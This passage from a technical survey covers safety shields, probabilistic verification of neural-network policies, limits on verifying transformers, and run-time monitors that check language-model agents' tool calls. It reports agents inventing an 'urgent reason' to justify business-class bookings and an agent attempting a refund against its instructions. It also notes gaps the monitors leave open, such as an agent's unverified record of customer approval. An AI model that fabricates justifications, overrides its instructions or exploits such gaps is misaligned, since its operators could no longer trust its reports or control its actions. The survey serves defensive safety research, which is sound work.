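Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a small slippery corridor, two drone-delivery tasks and a power-management problem. They used a greedy policy that ignored safety, a cautious one and a random one, with three limits for each task, for a total of 36 combinations. They measured the risk over 50-step runs and the share of the policy's choices that each shield allowed.

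The safest policy had no risk in any of these tasks, so r\*(s₀) was 0. This makes the δ rule useless, because no multiple of zero leaves room for a risky action. They therefore also tested a version that allows an action if it raises the risk by no more than a fixed amount. Some of the results were:

| Policy and limit | Risk without a shield | Choices allowed by the zero-risk shield | One-step shield: risk / choices allowed | Shield from logs: risk / choices allowed |
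|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy drone, 20% | 24.0% | 20.7% | 24.0% / about 100% | 20.0% / 65.6% |
| Greedy drone on a larger map, 20% | 91.2% | 16.0% | 13.9% / 91.5% | 20.0% / 74.3% |
| Greedy power manager, 5% | 47.9% | 77.1% | 47.9% / about 100% | 5.0% / 84.8% |
| Cautious drone, 5% | 1.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% / 72.8% | 1.1% / 85.5% |

The one-step shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations, and it often blocked either nothing or almost every risky choice. On the larger map, it met the limit and allowed more than the shield built from logs, but the designers could not have relied on this in advance.

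The shields built from logs always met the limit, and in most cases allowed more than any other safe shield. But they had an advantage, because each log contained a million steps of the policy the shield was then tested on. They would probably block more of a different policy's choices. The version without an existing log came fairly close, allowing 53.8% of the greedy drone's choices at the 20% limit.

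The pessimistic shield allowed almost nothing that the zero-risk shield blocked. The optimistic shield exceeded the limit in about half of the combinations. In the corridor, the random policy failed 73% of the time with or without the optimistic shield. A random policy spreads its risk over so many paths that no single one uses up the budget.

How much a shield allowed also depended on its memory. At the 20% limit, a shield built from logs allowed 23.9% of the greedy drone's choices when it used only the current state and 65.6% when it used the full history. On the power-management problem, though, the current-state shield sometimes allowed more, because it could apply what it had accepted in one run to other histories.

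Computing time was not a serious obstacle. The slowest shield handled about 700 decisions a second, and none needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. But the largest model had only about 87,000 states, and all the shields were given the model's exact probabilities.

### Asking the policy for a risk budget

The theorem applies to shields that receive only the history and the proposed choice. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it by requiring more information from the policy. The policy starts with a risk budget, and with each action it also outputs a budget for each possible next state. The shield checks that the average of these budgets does not exceed the current one, a rule that *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* later adopted, and that no state's budget is below the lowest risk achievable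 from that state.

This separates the three policies in the five-state example. Policy L declares a budget of 1 on the left and 0 on the right, which averages 0.5. Policy R declares the reverse. Policy LR would need 1 on both sides, but the shield doesn't allow an average of 1.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy trained with their shield is safe, and that the best of them earns as much reward as the best safe policy without a shield. Their shielded agents stayed within the risk limit throughout training and earned more reward than agents trained with two standard constrained methods. But the shielded agents learned more slowly than unshielded ones, especially where the obvious route was too dangerous, as in a task where the agent had to find a bridge instead of going straight across an area with lava.

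The abstract of *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* states that its shield admits every safe policy, which seems to contradict the theorem of Heck and colleagues. But the paper proves that some policy that obeys the shield earns almost as much reward, which doesn't mean that every safe policy passes unchanged. This guarantee is enough for training a new policy, but someone would still have to work out the budgets for an existing network that outputs only actions.

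*RECREG* (2026) gives each time step its own share of the permitted risk ε. If the shares add up to at most ε and a backup policy is safe enough from every starting state, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. In a 20-step mission with a 3% limit, equal shares would be 0.15% per step, so a single action with a 1% risk would exceed its share even if the rest of the mission carried no risk. *ProSh* (2025) uses a risk budget without a known environment model, but its budget rules hold only approximately.

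### Checking a finished policy instead

The theorem doesn't limit verification, because a verifier has the whole policy and can examine branches that a particular run doesn't take. In the five-state example, it would calculate a risk of 0.5 for L, 0.5 for R and 1 for LR, and accept only L and R.

The cautious drone's risk without a shield is 1.4%, far below the 5% limit, so a developer who calculated this could deploy it unchanged. The shield built from its own logs would still block 14.5% of its choices, and the zero-risk shield would block 44.6%. Verification is less useful for the greedy drone. It would show that the risk is 24%, above the 20% limit, but the developer would still have no acceptable policy. The shield built from logs lowers the risk to 20% and leaves about two-thirds of the drone's choices unchanged.

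For a finished policy, it therefore makes sense to calculate the risk first and add a shield only if the risk is too high. The calculation requires a model small enough to analyse together with the policy, and for neural policies in continuous environments, Bacci and Parker could typically bound the risk for only a few steps. Calculating the risk also doesn't help while the agent is still learning, because the policy keeps changing, whereas a shield with strong safety covers every version.

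## Mapping the unsafe inputs and shielding only there

A risk calculation can show that a finished policy needs a shield, but the shield then checks every decision, including the many that were already safe. Corsi and colleagues found that in Particle World, running a shield at every step multiplied the computing time by 31 to 40, although the shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions. If engineers knew beforehand where the policy was safe, they could leave the shield off there. For that they need a map of the unsafe inputs, which a verifier that returns only "sat" or "unsat" doesn't provide.

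### Counting the unsafe inputs

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, began with a count. They define the violation rate as the share of the inputs satisfying P for which the network produces the forbidden output Q. Take the one-input network from the verification example, with −0.1 in place of 0.2:

m = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.1.

The robot wrongly drives forward when m ≤ 0, which happens for every x up to 0.1. Since x runs from −1 to 1, the violation rate is 1.1/2, or 55%.

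An algorithm can calculate this rate by calling an ordinary verifier repeatedly. For each region, it uses the verifier to check whether any input violates the specification and whether any input satisfies it. The region's rate is 0% if no input violates the specification and 100% if every input does. Otherwise, the algorithm cuts the region in half and repeats the process on both halves. Rounding the inputs to a grid guarantees that the splitting eventually stops.

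Counting the violating inputs is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has. This is because the network that encodes a 3-SAT formula has exactly one violating input for each solution of the formula, so a program that counts violating inputs also counts solutions. Counting solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists. Mapping the violating inputs is at least as hard as counting them, because adding up the sizes of the map's regions gives the count.

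The exact method took more than three hours on networks with two inputs and 64 hidden units. With five inputs, it hadn't finished after 24 hours.

The team therefore wrote CountingProVe, a randomised algorithm that calculates a lower bound. It samples violations, cuts the region so that about half of the sample falls on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining region is small enough to count its violations exactly. After s cuts, it multiplies that count by 2ˢ. Each violation has a one-in-two chance of surviving each cut, so the result is right on average even if the cuts divide the violations unevenly.

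A single run can still give an answer that is far too high. CountingProVe therefore divides each result by 2^0.02, repeats the procedure 350 times and keeps the lowest result. Each run then has at most a 98.6% chance of being too high, so the chance that all 350 are too high is below 0.8%. Counting the safe inputs in the same way gives an upper bound on the violation rate.

The team applied this to one of the ten ACAS Xu properties, which covers encounters where the other aircraft is distant and much slower. In these encounters, the network must not give "clear of conflict" the highest score, because that would make it the least preferred advisory. Of the 45 networks, 34 violate this property. For one of them, CountingProVe took four hours to establish that the violation rate is between 2.35% and 5.22%.

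The paper converts the lower bound into at least 23,547 violating points, whereas an ordinary verifier would return a single counterexample. That number is 2.35% of 1,001 × 1,001, the number of points in a three-decimal grid over two inputs. The network has five inputs, so a full grid would contain far more violating points, which makes the percentage a better measure.

### From a count to a map

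CountingProVe doesn't show where the violations are. ε-ProVe, which the same group introduced in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023), maps them using sampling instead of the verifier.

It first adds an output to the network that is positive when the rule holds and negative when it doesn't, like m in the example. It then computes this output for 3,500 random inputs from the region. If all the values are positive, it labels the region safe, and if all are negative, it labels the region unsafe. Otherwise it halves the region along one input and examines each half. It stops when the pieces reach a minimum size ε and excludes any that are still mixed from the safe set.

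Here is what happens on the one-input network if ε is 0.125:

- The full range, −1 to 1, is mixed, so ε-ProVe cuts it at 0. The left half is unsafe throughout.
- The right half is mixed. Of its two halves, 0.5 to 1 is safe and 0 to 0.5 is mixed.
- The next cut finds that 0.25 to 0.5 is safe, and the one after that finds that 0.125 to 0.25 is safe.
- The last piece, 0 to 0.125, is mixed but too small to cut.

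The map therefore labels everything above 0.125 as safe. The true boundary is 0.1, so the map finds about 97% of the safe range.

The sampling can miss a small unsafe patch. But with 3,500 samples per box and no more than about 10,000 boxes, Marzari and colleagues can say with 99.9% confidence that at most 0.5% of each box labelled safe is unsafe.

ε-ProVe took less than half a second on the two-input networks that had taken the exact method more than three hours. The safe area it found was within 2% of the true figure.

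### How the mapping tools compare

In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues compare ε-ProVe with three other tools on the task of finding the inputs for which a network produces a given output. The figures come from *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025), which also gives the number of pieces in each map. VCAS is a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and Dubins rejoin is the task of bringing an aircraft back into formation.

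| Task | Tool | Share of the region found | Error | Pieces | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0% | 131 | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 15 | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.02% | 122 | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 15 | 0.3 s |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 1,002 | 656 s |
| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.0% | 0.3% | 4,929 | 260 s |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 136 | 66 s |

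The exact method can't handle networks as large as the one for Dubins rejoin. PREMAP uses linear bounds like those in α,β-CROWN, so its maps contain no errors, but it missed the 90% target on this task. ε-ProVe ran into memory problems and missed the target too.

RF-ProVe trains many shallow decision trees on 20,000 labelled samples and collects the leaves that seem to contain only the desired inputs. It then tests each leaf with up to about 1,400 new samples and discards any that fail. For Dubins rejoin, this test reduced the share of the map that was wrong from about 3.4% to 0.3%.

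The number of boxes matters if a robot has to look up its current state in the map before every action. A map with 4,929 boxes takes longer to search than one with 136, and the map saves time only if the lookup is faster than running the shield.

### What a shield costs at run time

The overhead in Particle World was so high partly because the policy was small enough to run very quickly on a laptop. It was a network with only 484 parameters, while the shield consisted of 1,000 temporal-logic formulas. In Mapless Navigation, the same number of formulas multiplied the computing time by only 4.4 to 4.8.

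Other kinds of shield add much less overhead. The shield for the single-lane vehicle only compares a distance with a number from a table. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) reports that shielding took less than 15% of the training time in every case study, even with unoptimised Python code. This figure isn't directly comparable with those from Particle World, because training time also includes updating the network, which is slow. But it suggests that high overhead is a problem with particular shields, such as those that call a solver at every step, and not with shielding in general.

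### Five steps to a part-time shield

To reduce the overhead, Corsi and colleagues developed verification-guided shielding, which uses a map of the policy to decide when the shield should run. They applied it to the five best agents from each task. In Particle World, these were the five that had no collisions in testing but still had unsafe inputs. A full shield eliminated their collisions. The new method has five steps:

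1. **Split.** ε-ProVe divides the input space into boxes that are probably safe and boxes that are not. This took four to eight minutes per policy in Particle World.
2. **Verify.** Marabou checks every box that ε-ProVe labelled safe. If it finds a counterexample, the box joins the unsafe set. This took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours on a cluster with 160 processors.
3. **Cluster.** A program merges neighbouring unsafe boxes into larger ones, because there were about 60,000 of them on average. This took between 12 seconds and about four minutes.
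4. **Encode.** A solver turns the merged boxes into a single logical formula and simplifies it, which took 22 to 44 seconds.
5. **Shield.** Software synthesises the shield, which took under three seconds. At run time, the robot checks whether its current state lies in the unsafe set and calls the shield only if it does.

The second step turns a probable guarantee into a proof. Marabou doesn't need to check the boxes labelled unsafe, since treating a safe box as unsafe does no harm. For the same reason, a box on which Marabou ran out of time should also count as unsafe. The published pseudocode moves a box to the unsafe set only when Marabou finds a counterexample, but this made no difference here. No query timed out, because the whole step took less than the three hours allowed for a single query.

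Merging unsafe boxes can put safe inputs into the unsafe set. Suppose the inputs from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.2 to 0.3 are unsafe, and the program merges them into one box from 0 to 0.3. At 0.15, the robot will call the shield unnecessarily, which wastes time. The method stays sound however many unsafe boxes the program merges, because the shield still runs wherever the policy is unsafe. Merging everything into a single box would bring back the full-time shield. Merging safe boxes would be dangerous, because the larger box might include an unsafe input between them.

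### How much time the map saved

The times below are multiples of the time without a shield. Each range covers five policies.

| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the full shield | 31.1–40.0× | 4.4–4.8× |
| Steps on which the part-time shield ran | 29–45% | 1–62% |
| Time with the part-time shield | 13.1–21.5× | 1.5–3.6× |
| Time saved | 41–65% | 21–71% |

The 71% is probably a misprint, since that policy's own figures, 1.6 and 4.5, give a saving of about 64%.

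These savings are worthwhile, but the part-time shield in Particle World still multiplied computing time by at least 13. It also ran far more often than necessary. For one policy, it was active on 44.5% of steps, although the full shield had changed only 5.3% of that policy's actions.

If a full shield takes S units of time per step, a lookup takes L, and the shield runs on a share a of the steps, the part-time version takes L + aS per step on average. It saves time only if L is less than (1 − a)S. With the time needed to run the network as one unit, S was about 39 and a was 28.6% for the policy with the highest overhead in Particle World. The shield would therefore take about 11 units per step on average. The measured total was 14.1, which leaves roughly two for the lookup after subtracting one for the network. Most of the overhead still comes from the shield, so a more precise map would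 help more than a faster lookup, and safer policies would help too.

### What the guarantee depends on

The team skipped the Marabou step in Mapless Navigation to save time, so the guarantee there is only the probabilistic one from ε-ProVe. The largest savings in the table therefore come without a proof that the unshielded regions are safe. The team also left the encoding step out of the timing for both tasks, because looking up a state in the formula was slightly slower than searching the boxes directly.

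The definition of a violation is a less obvious weakness. According to an appendix, the verification typically counted an unsafe action as a violation only if it outscored the other actions by a given margin. If an unsafe action scored highest by less than that margin, the region could still pass, and the robot would then act there without a shield. A strict guarantee would instead require the safe action to outscore the unsafe ones by a margin.

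Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes access to the environment's dynamics and requires experts to write the rules in logic. Marabou also supports only some activation functions.

The method also gives up a shield's independence from the network, because engineers have to repeat the first four steps whenever they retrain the policy. But failing to map part of the input space does not make the system unsafe, because engineers treat the unmapped part as unsafe and run the shield there. If a network were too large to map, the shield would have to run all the time.

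### Mapping a small part of a large policy

Corsi, Kim and Fox, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, have since tried to apply the method to policies that are much too large to map. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), they split the policy into two parts. A large controller, built on pretrained vision and language models, interprets camera images and instructions. It passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network also receives readings from safety sensors, such as lidar, and chooses the action.

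The design, called FEARL, requires a map only for the small network. A region counts as safe only if the network acts safely there for every list of numbers the controller could send, so the result holds even if the controller's interpretation of the scene is completely wrong. FEARL works only for rules that can be checked with the safety sensors. It couldn't enforce a rule against putting a glass near the edge of a table, for example, because checking that would require the camera.

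The team tested FEARL in simulation on a simple arena, a wheeled indoor robot with two different controllers, and a four-legged outdoor robot:

| Task | Input space mapped as safe | Actions changed | Violations without and with shield | Success without and with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 99.4% | 0.09% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 0.12% | 1.3% / 0% | 73.1% / 71.3% |
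| Indoor, SmolVLA controller | 91.2% | 1.13% | 2.7% / 0% | 80.1% / 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 0.74% | 1.6% / 0% | 89.6% / 87.2% |

Mapping took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes. The shield prevented every violation in these tests, usually with little loss of performance. The exception was the controller based on SmolVLA, a ready-made vision-language-action model. Its success rate fell by almost 12 percentage points, although the shield changed only about one action in 90.

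This result also shows that the size of the safe region is a poor guide to the shield's effect. The SmolVLA version had a larger safe region than the custom one, but the shield changed its actions about nine times as often. The effect depends on how often the robot enters the remaining region and what it does there.

Corsi, Kim and Fox prove a bound that includes this factor. They define d as the highest density of the robot's visits anywhere in the input space, where an even spread over the whole space would give 1. If at most a share ρ of the safe region is wrongly labelled, and the safe region makes up a share μ of the input space, the rate of violations is at most

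ρ · d · μ.

For the indoor robot with the custom controller, ρ is 0.5% and μ is 0.789. If the robot visited all inputs equally often, the bound would be about 0.4%. If it visited some inputs 50 times as often as that, the bound would rise to about 20%. Robots spend most of their time in a small part of the input space, so the bound may be very loose.

A second bound, on the reward lost through shielding, is even looser. It is the number of steps times d, times the share of the input space outside the safe region, times the highest possible return. For the same robot, with 500 steps and 21.1% of the space outside that region, the bound is more than 100 times the highest possible return, so it is not useful.

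FEARL uses ε-ProVe without the Marabou step, so its guarantee is entirely probabilistic. FEARL also includes a test on a real indoor robot. The robot had no collisions in 18 episodes with the shield, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% without it, and its success rate was 61.1% either way. This is one of the few tests of the method outside a simulator, but 18 episodes without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%.

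To make the map for the real robot manageable, the team used only 100 samples per region instead of 3,500. They report an error of at most 0.5% with 97.6% confidence. But by the formula behind ε-ProVe, 100 safe samples are only enough to conclude that the error is at most about 3.7% at that confidence, even for a single box.

### Correcting the policy where it fails

A map of unsafe regions can also be used to build the safety layer itself. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025) uses these regions to construct a control barrier function, which addresses the hardest part of the barrier method, finding the function. The resulting safety layer can correct any navigation policy, but it inherits the uncertainty of the sampling that produced the map.

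Another option is to repair the policy where it fails, so that it no longer needs a separate shield. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) does this for controllers that divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each, much like those Trainify produces. Its method, ReachECO, follows the controller and its environment forwards over many steps to find states from which the controller might fail.

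The action that needs changing may come well before the failure. In the single-lane example, a vehicle at speed 2 with no free cells ahead will crash whatever it does. ReachECO would find no safe action there and go back one step, to the state where the vehicle is at speed 1 with three free cells ahead. It would then replace "accelerate" with an action such as "keep speed", after which the vehicle can still stop. If repairs require different actions in the same cell, a solver looks for a combination that satisfies all of them and stays close to the original policy.

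In one test, a simulated car had no unsafe runs in 1,000 trials, but the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed the action in 39 cells, which took 42 seconds, and then proved the car safe over the period it analysed. Some of those cells may have been safe already, because the analysis overestimates where the car can go.

In a second test, ReachECO repaired five controllers for following another vehicle and proved them safe for an unlimited time. The repairs also raised their average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. When given the set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, ReachECO changed about 8% of the controllers' decisions. Two methods that retrained the controllers until a verifier accepted them changed 48% and 97% of decisions.

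These results address the complaint that a verifier can show engineers that a policy is faulty but gives them no way to fix it. The repair is a small addition to the controller's circuit that runs largely in parallel with it, which avoids the overhead of calling a solver at every step. However, ReachECO needs a model of the environment's dynamics and works only with controllers that divide the state space into cells. Kresse and colleagues tested it on systems with few dimensions and call scaling it to larger ones the most important challenge ahead.

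## Whether either approach extends to language-model agents

FEARL can leave its large vision and language models out of the proof because a small network chooses the robot's actions. A typical language-model agent has no such network. One large model processes the request, chooses each action and writes it as text. Most of these actions are tool calls, such as a command to book a flight or look up an order. Ordinary software runs the call and returns the result to the model as text. Developers who want a guarantee can analyse the model itself or check each call before the software runs it.

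### Why language models are hard to verify

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for coming next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which rely on an operation called attention. For each token, attention computes scores s₁ to s_K for how relevant each of the K tokens in the text is. A function called softmax turns these scores into weights,

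aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K)),

and the model combines information from the tokens in proportion to the weights.

Splitting a ReLU network into cases makes it linear within each case. Attention stays nonlinear, because each score is a product of two quantities that both depend on the input, and softmax makes every weight depend on every score. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) gives these two features as the reason transformers are harder to verify than earlier networks.

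*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a verifier misses a proof because it ignores the links between attention weights. Suppose the first of three weights lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to be equal, so the verifier can't prove that the first token gets the most attention. But the weights always add up to 1. Since the first is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, the second is at most 0.3, and the first must be the largest.

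Researchers have made progress on softmax itself. At each attention step, a verifier typically needs the lowest possible value of a sum c₁a₁ + … + c_K a_K, knowing only a range for each score. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves that the minimum occurs when the tokens with the smallest coefficients have their highest scores and all the others have their lowest. With 16 tokens, the verifier need only try 17 combinations instead of 65,536. The researchers tried to prove that small models that read handwritten digits would give the same answer after slight changes to the pixels. For a model that only distinguishes 0 from 1, the share of images with a proof rose from 20% to 78%. For a model that recognises all ten digits, it rose from 0.1% to 1.2%.

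Input length is another problem. Marzari and colleagues list transformer policies as an open challenge partly because they act on histories of varying length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model would, in the worst case, have to try every text. A proof that covers many texts therefore needs a structured set of inputs, such as all texts that match a given pattern.

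The biggest obstacle may be writing the specification. For the aircraft networks, the forbidden output Q is an inequality between five numbers. A language model outputs scores for the next token, and nobody knows how to write "harmful" as an inequality between those scores. Whether a text does harm depends on what it means, who reads it and what they do next. The same command might delete a temporary file on one computer and a company's only customer records on another.

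### The largest transformers verified so far

Engineers can still state narrower properties, for instance that a small change to the input doesn't change the model's most likely next token. The largest transformer with a published result of this kind for the whole network appears to be the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It has 124 million parameters, about as many as the image classifier VGG16.

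Zhang and colleagues tested it on 50 inputs, allowing each number in a token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it in the model) to vary by up to 0.002. They certified that the model's first choice of next token stayed the same for 45 inputs when they compared only the 20 most likely tokens, and for 20 inputs when they compared the full vocabulary. They also analysed a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, but only to find which token gets the most attention in one layer. That worked in 41% of cases and took about 45 minutes per input.

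These results cover very little. A change of 0.002 is at most 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certified region around a sentence contains no other sentence, not even one that differs by a single word. Zhang and colleagues call their results sound, but whenever a result spans several layers, they estimate one source of error from samples and double the estimate as a safety margin. The GPT-2 result is therefore strong evidence but not quite a proof. A search for counterexamples in 450 checks found none.

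Memory also limits verification. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports that a single layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. Dividing the weights between two graphics processors cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide fully connected networks and produced exactly the same bounds. More hardware will probably allow proofs about larger models, but people will still have to define harm.

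Some researchers analyse the texts a model could generate rather than the calculations inside it. *Veriphi* (2026) describes a tool for this, BEAVER, which systematically explores possible outputs. It checks rules that, when satisfied by a whole text, are also satisfied by every beginning of that text.

### Why tool calls suit a shield

A shield for an agent avoids most of these difficulties. A tool call has a name and a list of arguments, such as book_flight with an origin, a destination and a class. A program can read the call, check it against a rule and refuse to run it. The rule is also specific, such as requiring the agent to identify the customer before opening the customer's order.

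Shielding tool calls works best when each tool does one thing. For example, the name and arguments of a call to book_flight largely determine what will happen. If a tool runs any program the agent writes, the shield has to work out what that program would do, which can be as hard as the original problem. The shield also can't control what the agent tells people in conversation.

With simple blocking, an agent that doesn't understand why its call failed may also repeat it until it runs out of time, much like the Particle World agent that got stuck at the shortcut.

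### From a written manual to a shield

To deal with this, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, built a shield that also advises the agent what to do next. It starts from a manual written for human staff. In their running example, the manual covers business travel and has three rules:

- Check the distance before any booking.
- Don't book a flight for less than 500 km.
- Book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is left.

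Three copies of a language model, Claude Opus 5, first turn the manual into formal rules. One copy translates the manual, and another invents sequences of tool calls and labels each as allowed or forbidden under it. An ordinary program then checks whether the formal rules match these labels and returns any disagreement to the translator. The translator can revise the rules or dispute the label, and the third copy settles any remaining disagreements. Agreement doesn't prove the translation is right, because the copy that labeled the sequences may have misread the manual in the same way as the translator.

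The temporal rules use linear temporal logic. For a trip from x to y, they are:

1. ¬(train(x, y) ∨ flight(x, y)) W checked(x, y)
2. □(short(x, y) ⇒ □¬flight(x, y))
3. ◇(train_ok(x, y) ∨ flight_ok(x, y))

The operator W means "weak until", so the first formula forbids any booking until the agent has checked the distance, and forbids it forever if the agent never does. The second forbids flights on a route once the agent has found it to be under 500 km. The third requires a successful booking before the agent finishes. Each formula applies to one route at a time, so a check for Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal.

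The business-class rule restricts an argument rather than the order of calls. MENTOR writes it as a condition for the solver Z3 that if the class is "business", the history must show an urgent reason and no economy seat. Arguments can be any text or number, so nobody could list every permitted call, but a solver can check a given value or find an allowed one.

Next, a program turns the temporal rules into a game like the one for the single-lane vehicle, except that the agent chooses tool calls and the environment chooses their results. Each state of the game records what the agent still has to do. The program marks calls that would break a rule immediately or make breaking one later unavoidable, and it also marks calls that would bring the task closer to completion. It does this once per manual, and the resulting shield is used for every task.

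Suppose an employee asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago. A separate language model, the labeler, reads the request and records the route, the class and the absence of an urgent reason. The agent tries to book a train straight away. The shield blocks the call, quotes the rule about distance and suggests checking the distance first. The agent checks and finds that the trip is 700 km, so flying is allowed. It then tries to book business class, but the shield blocks the call because the labeler found no urgent reason. An economy booking goes through. The shield lets the agent end the session only after this booking, or once the agent has reached a preset limit on calls.

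In Anand and colleagues' tests, unshielded agents often invented an urgent reason to justify business class. An invented reason doesn't work with the shield, because the labeler takes the reason from the employee's request, not from the agent.

The shield can deliver its advice as text in the tool's reply. If developers can access the model's next-token probabilities, the shield can also act while the model is writing. It sets a token's probability to zero if the token could lead only to forbidden tool names, and raises the probability of tokens that lead to useful calls. It still checks the finished call, because two arguments that are each acceptable may be forbidden together.

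### How much MENTOR helped

Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and measured Pass^5, the share of tasks on which all five runs succeeded. The shield raised Pass^5 from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini on airline tasks. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on retail tasks, it rose from 23% to 26%, a gain well within the margin of error of about six points on each figure. Across all eight combinations of these two models and four sets of tasks, the gains ranged from 3 to 27 points.

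Pass^5 makes differences look larger than they are in single runs. If every task were equally hard, the rise from 34% to 61% would correspond to a rise in the single-run success rate from about 81% to 91%. Pass^5 is still useful to a company that wants the same procedure followed every time.

Weaker models improved the most. On a set of banking tasks from another benchmark, Llama 3.1 completed none of the tasks five times in a row without the shield, and 76% of them with it. Other guardrails helped less, often because they only blocked calls and the agent kept repeating the blocked calls.

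The shield's decisions are only as reliable as the translation and the labels. Compliance dropped when weaker models did the translation. Small open models also labeled poorly at first, but one did well enough after being fine-tuned on GPT-4.1's labels. Anand and colleagues don't claim that either step is always correct. Writing the rules by hand would not remove the problem, because people also make mistakes in temporal logic.

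### What "100% conformance" covers

Agents in two similar systems reportedly never broke a rule. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues describe one of these systems, Agent-C, in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025). Its rules can refer to the company's database as well as to earlier calls. For example, before an agent opens an order, it must have found the customer's ID, and the database must show that the order belongs to that customer. While the model writes a call, a solver checks whether some continuation of the session could still satisfy every rule. If not, the model goes back and writes something else.

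In one test, a customer who had paid by card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund, against its written instructions. With Agent-C, the model refused and passed the case to a human.

In ordinary retail tasks, Agent-C raised Sonnet 4.5's rate of obeying the rules from 93% to 100% and its success rate from 77% to 80%. The difference was larger in 17 retail tasks designed to trick the agent, where Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in five tasks without Agent-C and in none with it.

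Kamath and colleagues also prove that every session that ends normally satisfies the rules, assuming that no other program changes the database in the meantime. For actions that require the customer's approval, the guarantee also depends on the agent recording that approval accurately. The agent does this by calling action_confirmed, a tool the team added. The shield can check that the agent recorded an approval, but not that the customer gave one.

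The other system, *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), combines a shield with verification, but it verifies a plan rather than a trained policy. Before the agent acts, a language model writes the plan as a short program with branches. The program verifier Dafny then tries to prove that every call has valid arguments, that the plan can't get stuck and that every path through it obeys the rules.

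In one example, a customer wants to cancel a reservation, and the airline requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't taken any of the flights. The model's first plan looks up the reservation, checks that the booking is less than 24 hours old and cancels it. Dafny rejects this plan because one path reaches the cancellation without the check on flights, and the model has to repair it. A plan of this size is far easier to analyse than the network that wrote it. With a library of ready-made sub-plans for common procedures, 65 of 68 plans passed within the permitted number of attempts.

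The agent may still depart from a verified plan, so a monitor checks every call at run time. He and colleagues measured what each part contributed on 50 airline tasks. The figures are the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule:

| Parts in use | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 74% | 54% |
| Verified plan | 80% | 56% |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 80% | 58% |
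| Verified plan, sub-plans and monitor | 100% | 100% |

The perfect score therefore comes from the monitor, which is a shield. The plan mainly helps the agent finish its tasks. With the full system, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90% of the retail tasks without breaking a rule, compared with 47% when it worked alone. But on the airline and retail tasks, planning raised the cost per task to between 1.7 and 6.7 times that of an unguarded agent.

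A score of 100% means that the agents obeyed the formal rules. Since the monitor blocks exactly what the score counts as a violation, anything lower would mean that the monitor had a bug. Soteria had 24, 33 and 41 formal rules for the three sets of tasks, covering only policy rules that a program can check from the record of tool calls. A language model drafted them, and He and colleagues compared them with the policy clause by clause. The researchers also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

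An agent that does nothing also scores 100%. Soteria's success rates ranged from 9% to 90% across models and tasks, and were lowest on long tasks with files and terminals. Without a guardrail, Opus 4.6 finished 30% of these long tasks, but only 12% without breaking a rule. With Soteria, it finished 19%, all within the rules.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks what any system of this kind could achieve. His example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules:

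- Never email personal information to anyone who isn't on an approved list.
- Never transfer more than a fixed amount to one recipient in a day.
- Send nothing after the user withdraws access.

Ray studies gates, which allow or block each action before it happens. A gate enforces a policy if it never lets a violation through and never interferes with an agent that obeys the policy. Ray proves that, if a gate always has true answers to the questions its rules depend on, it can enforce a policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise which histories are still acceptable.

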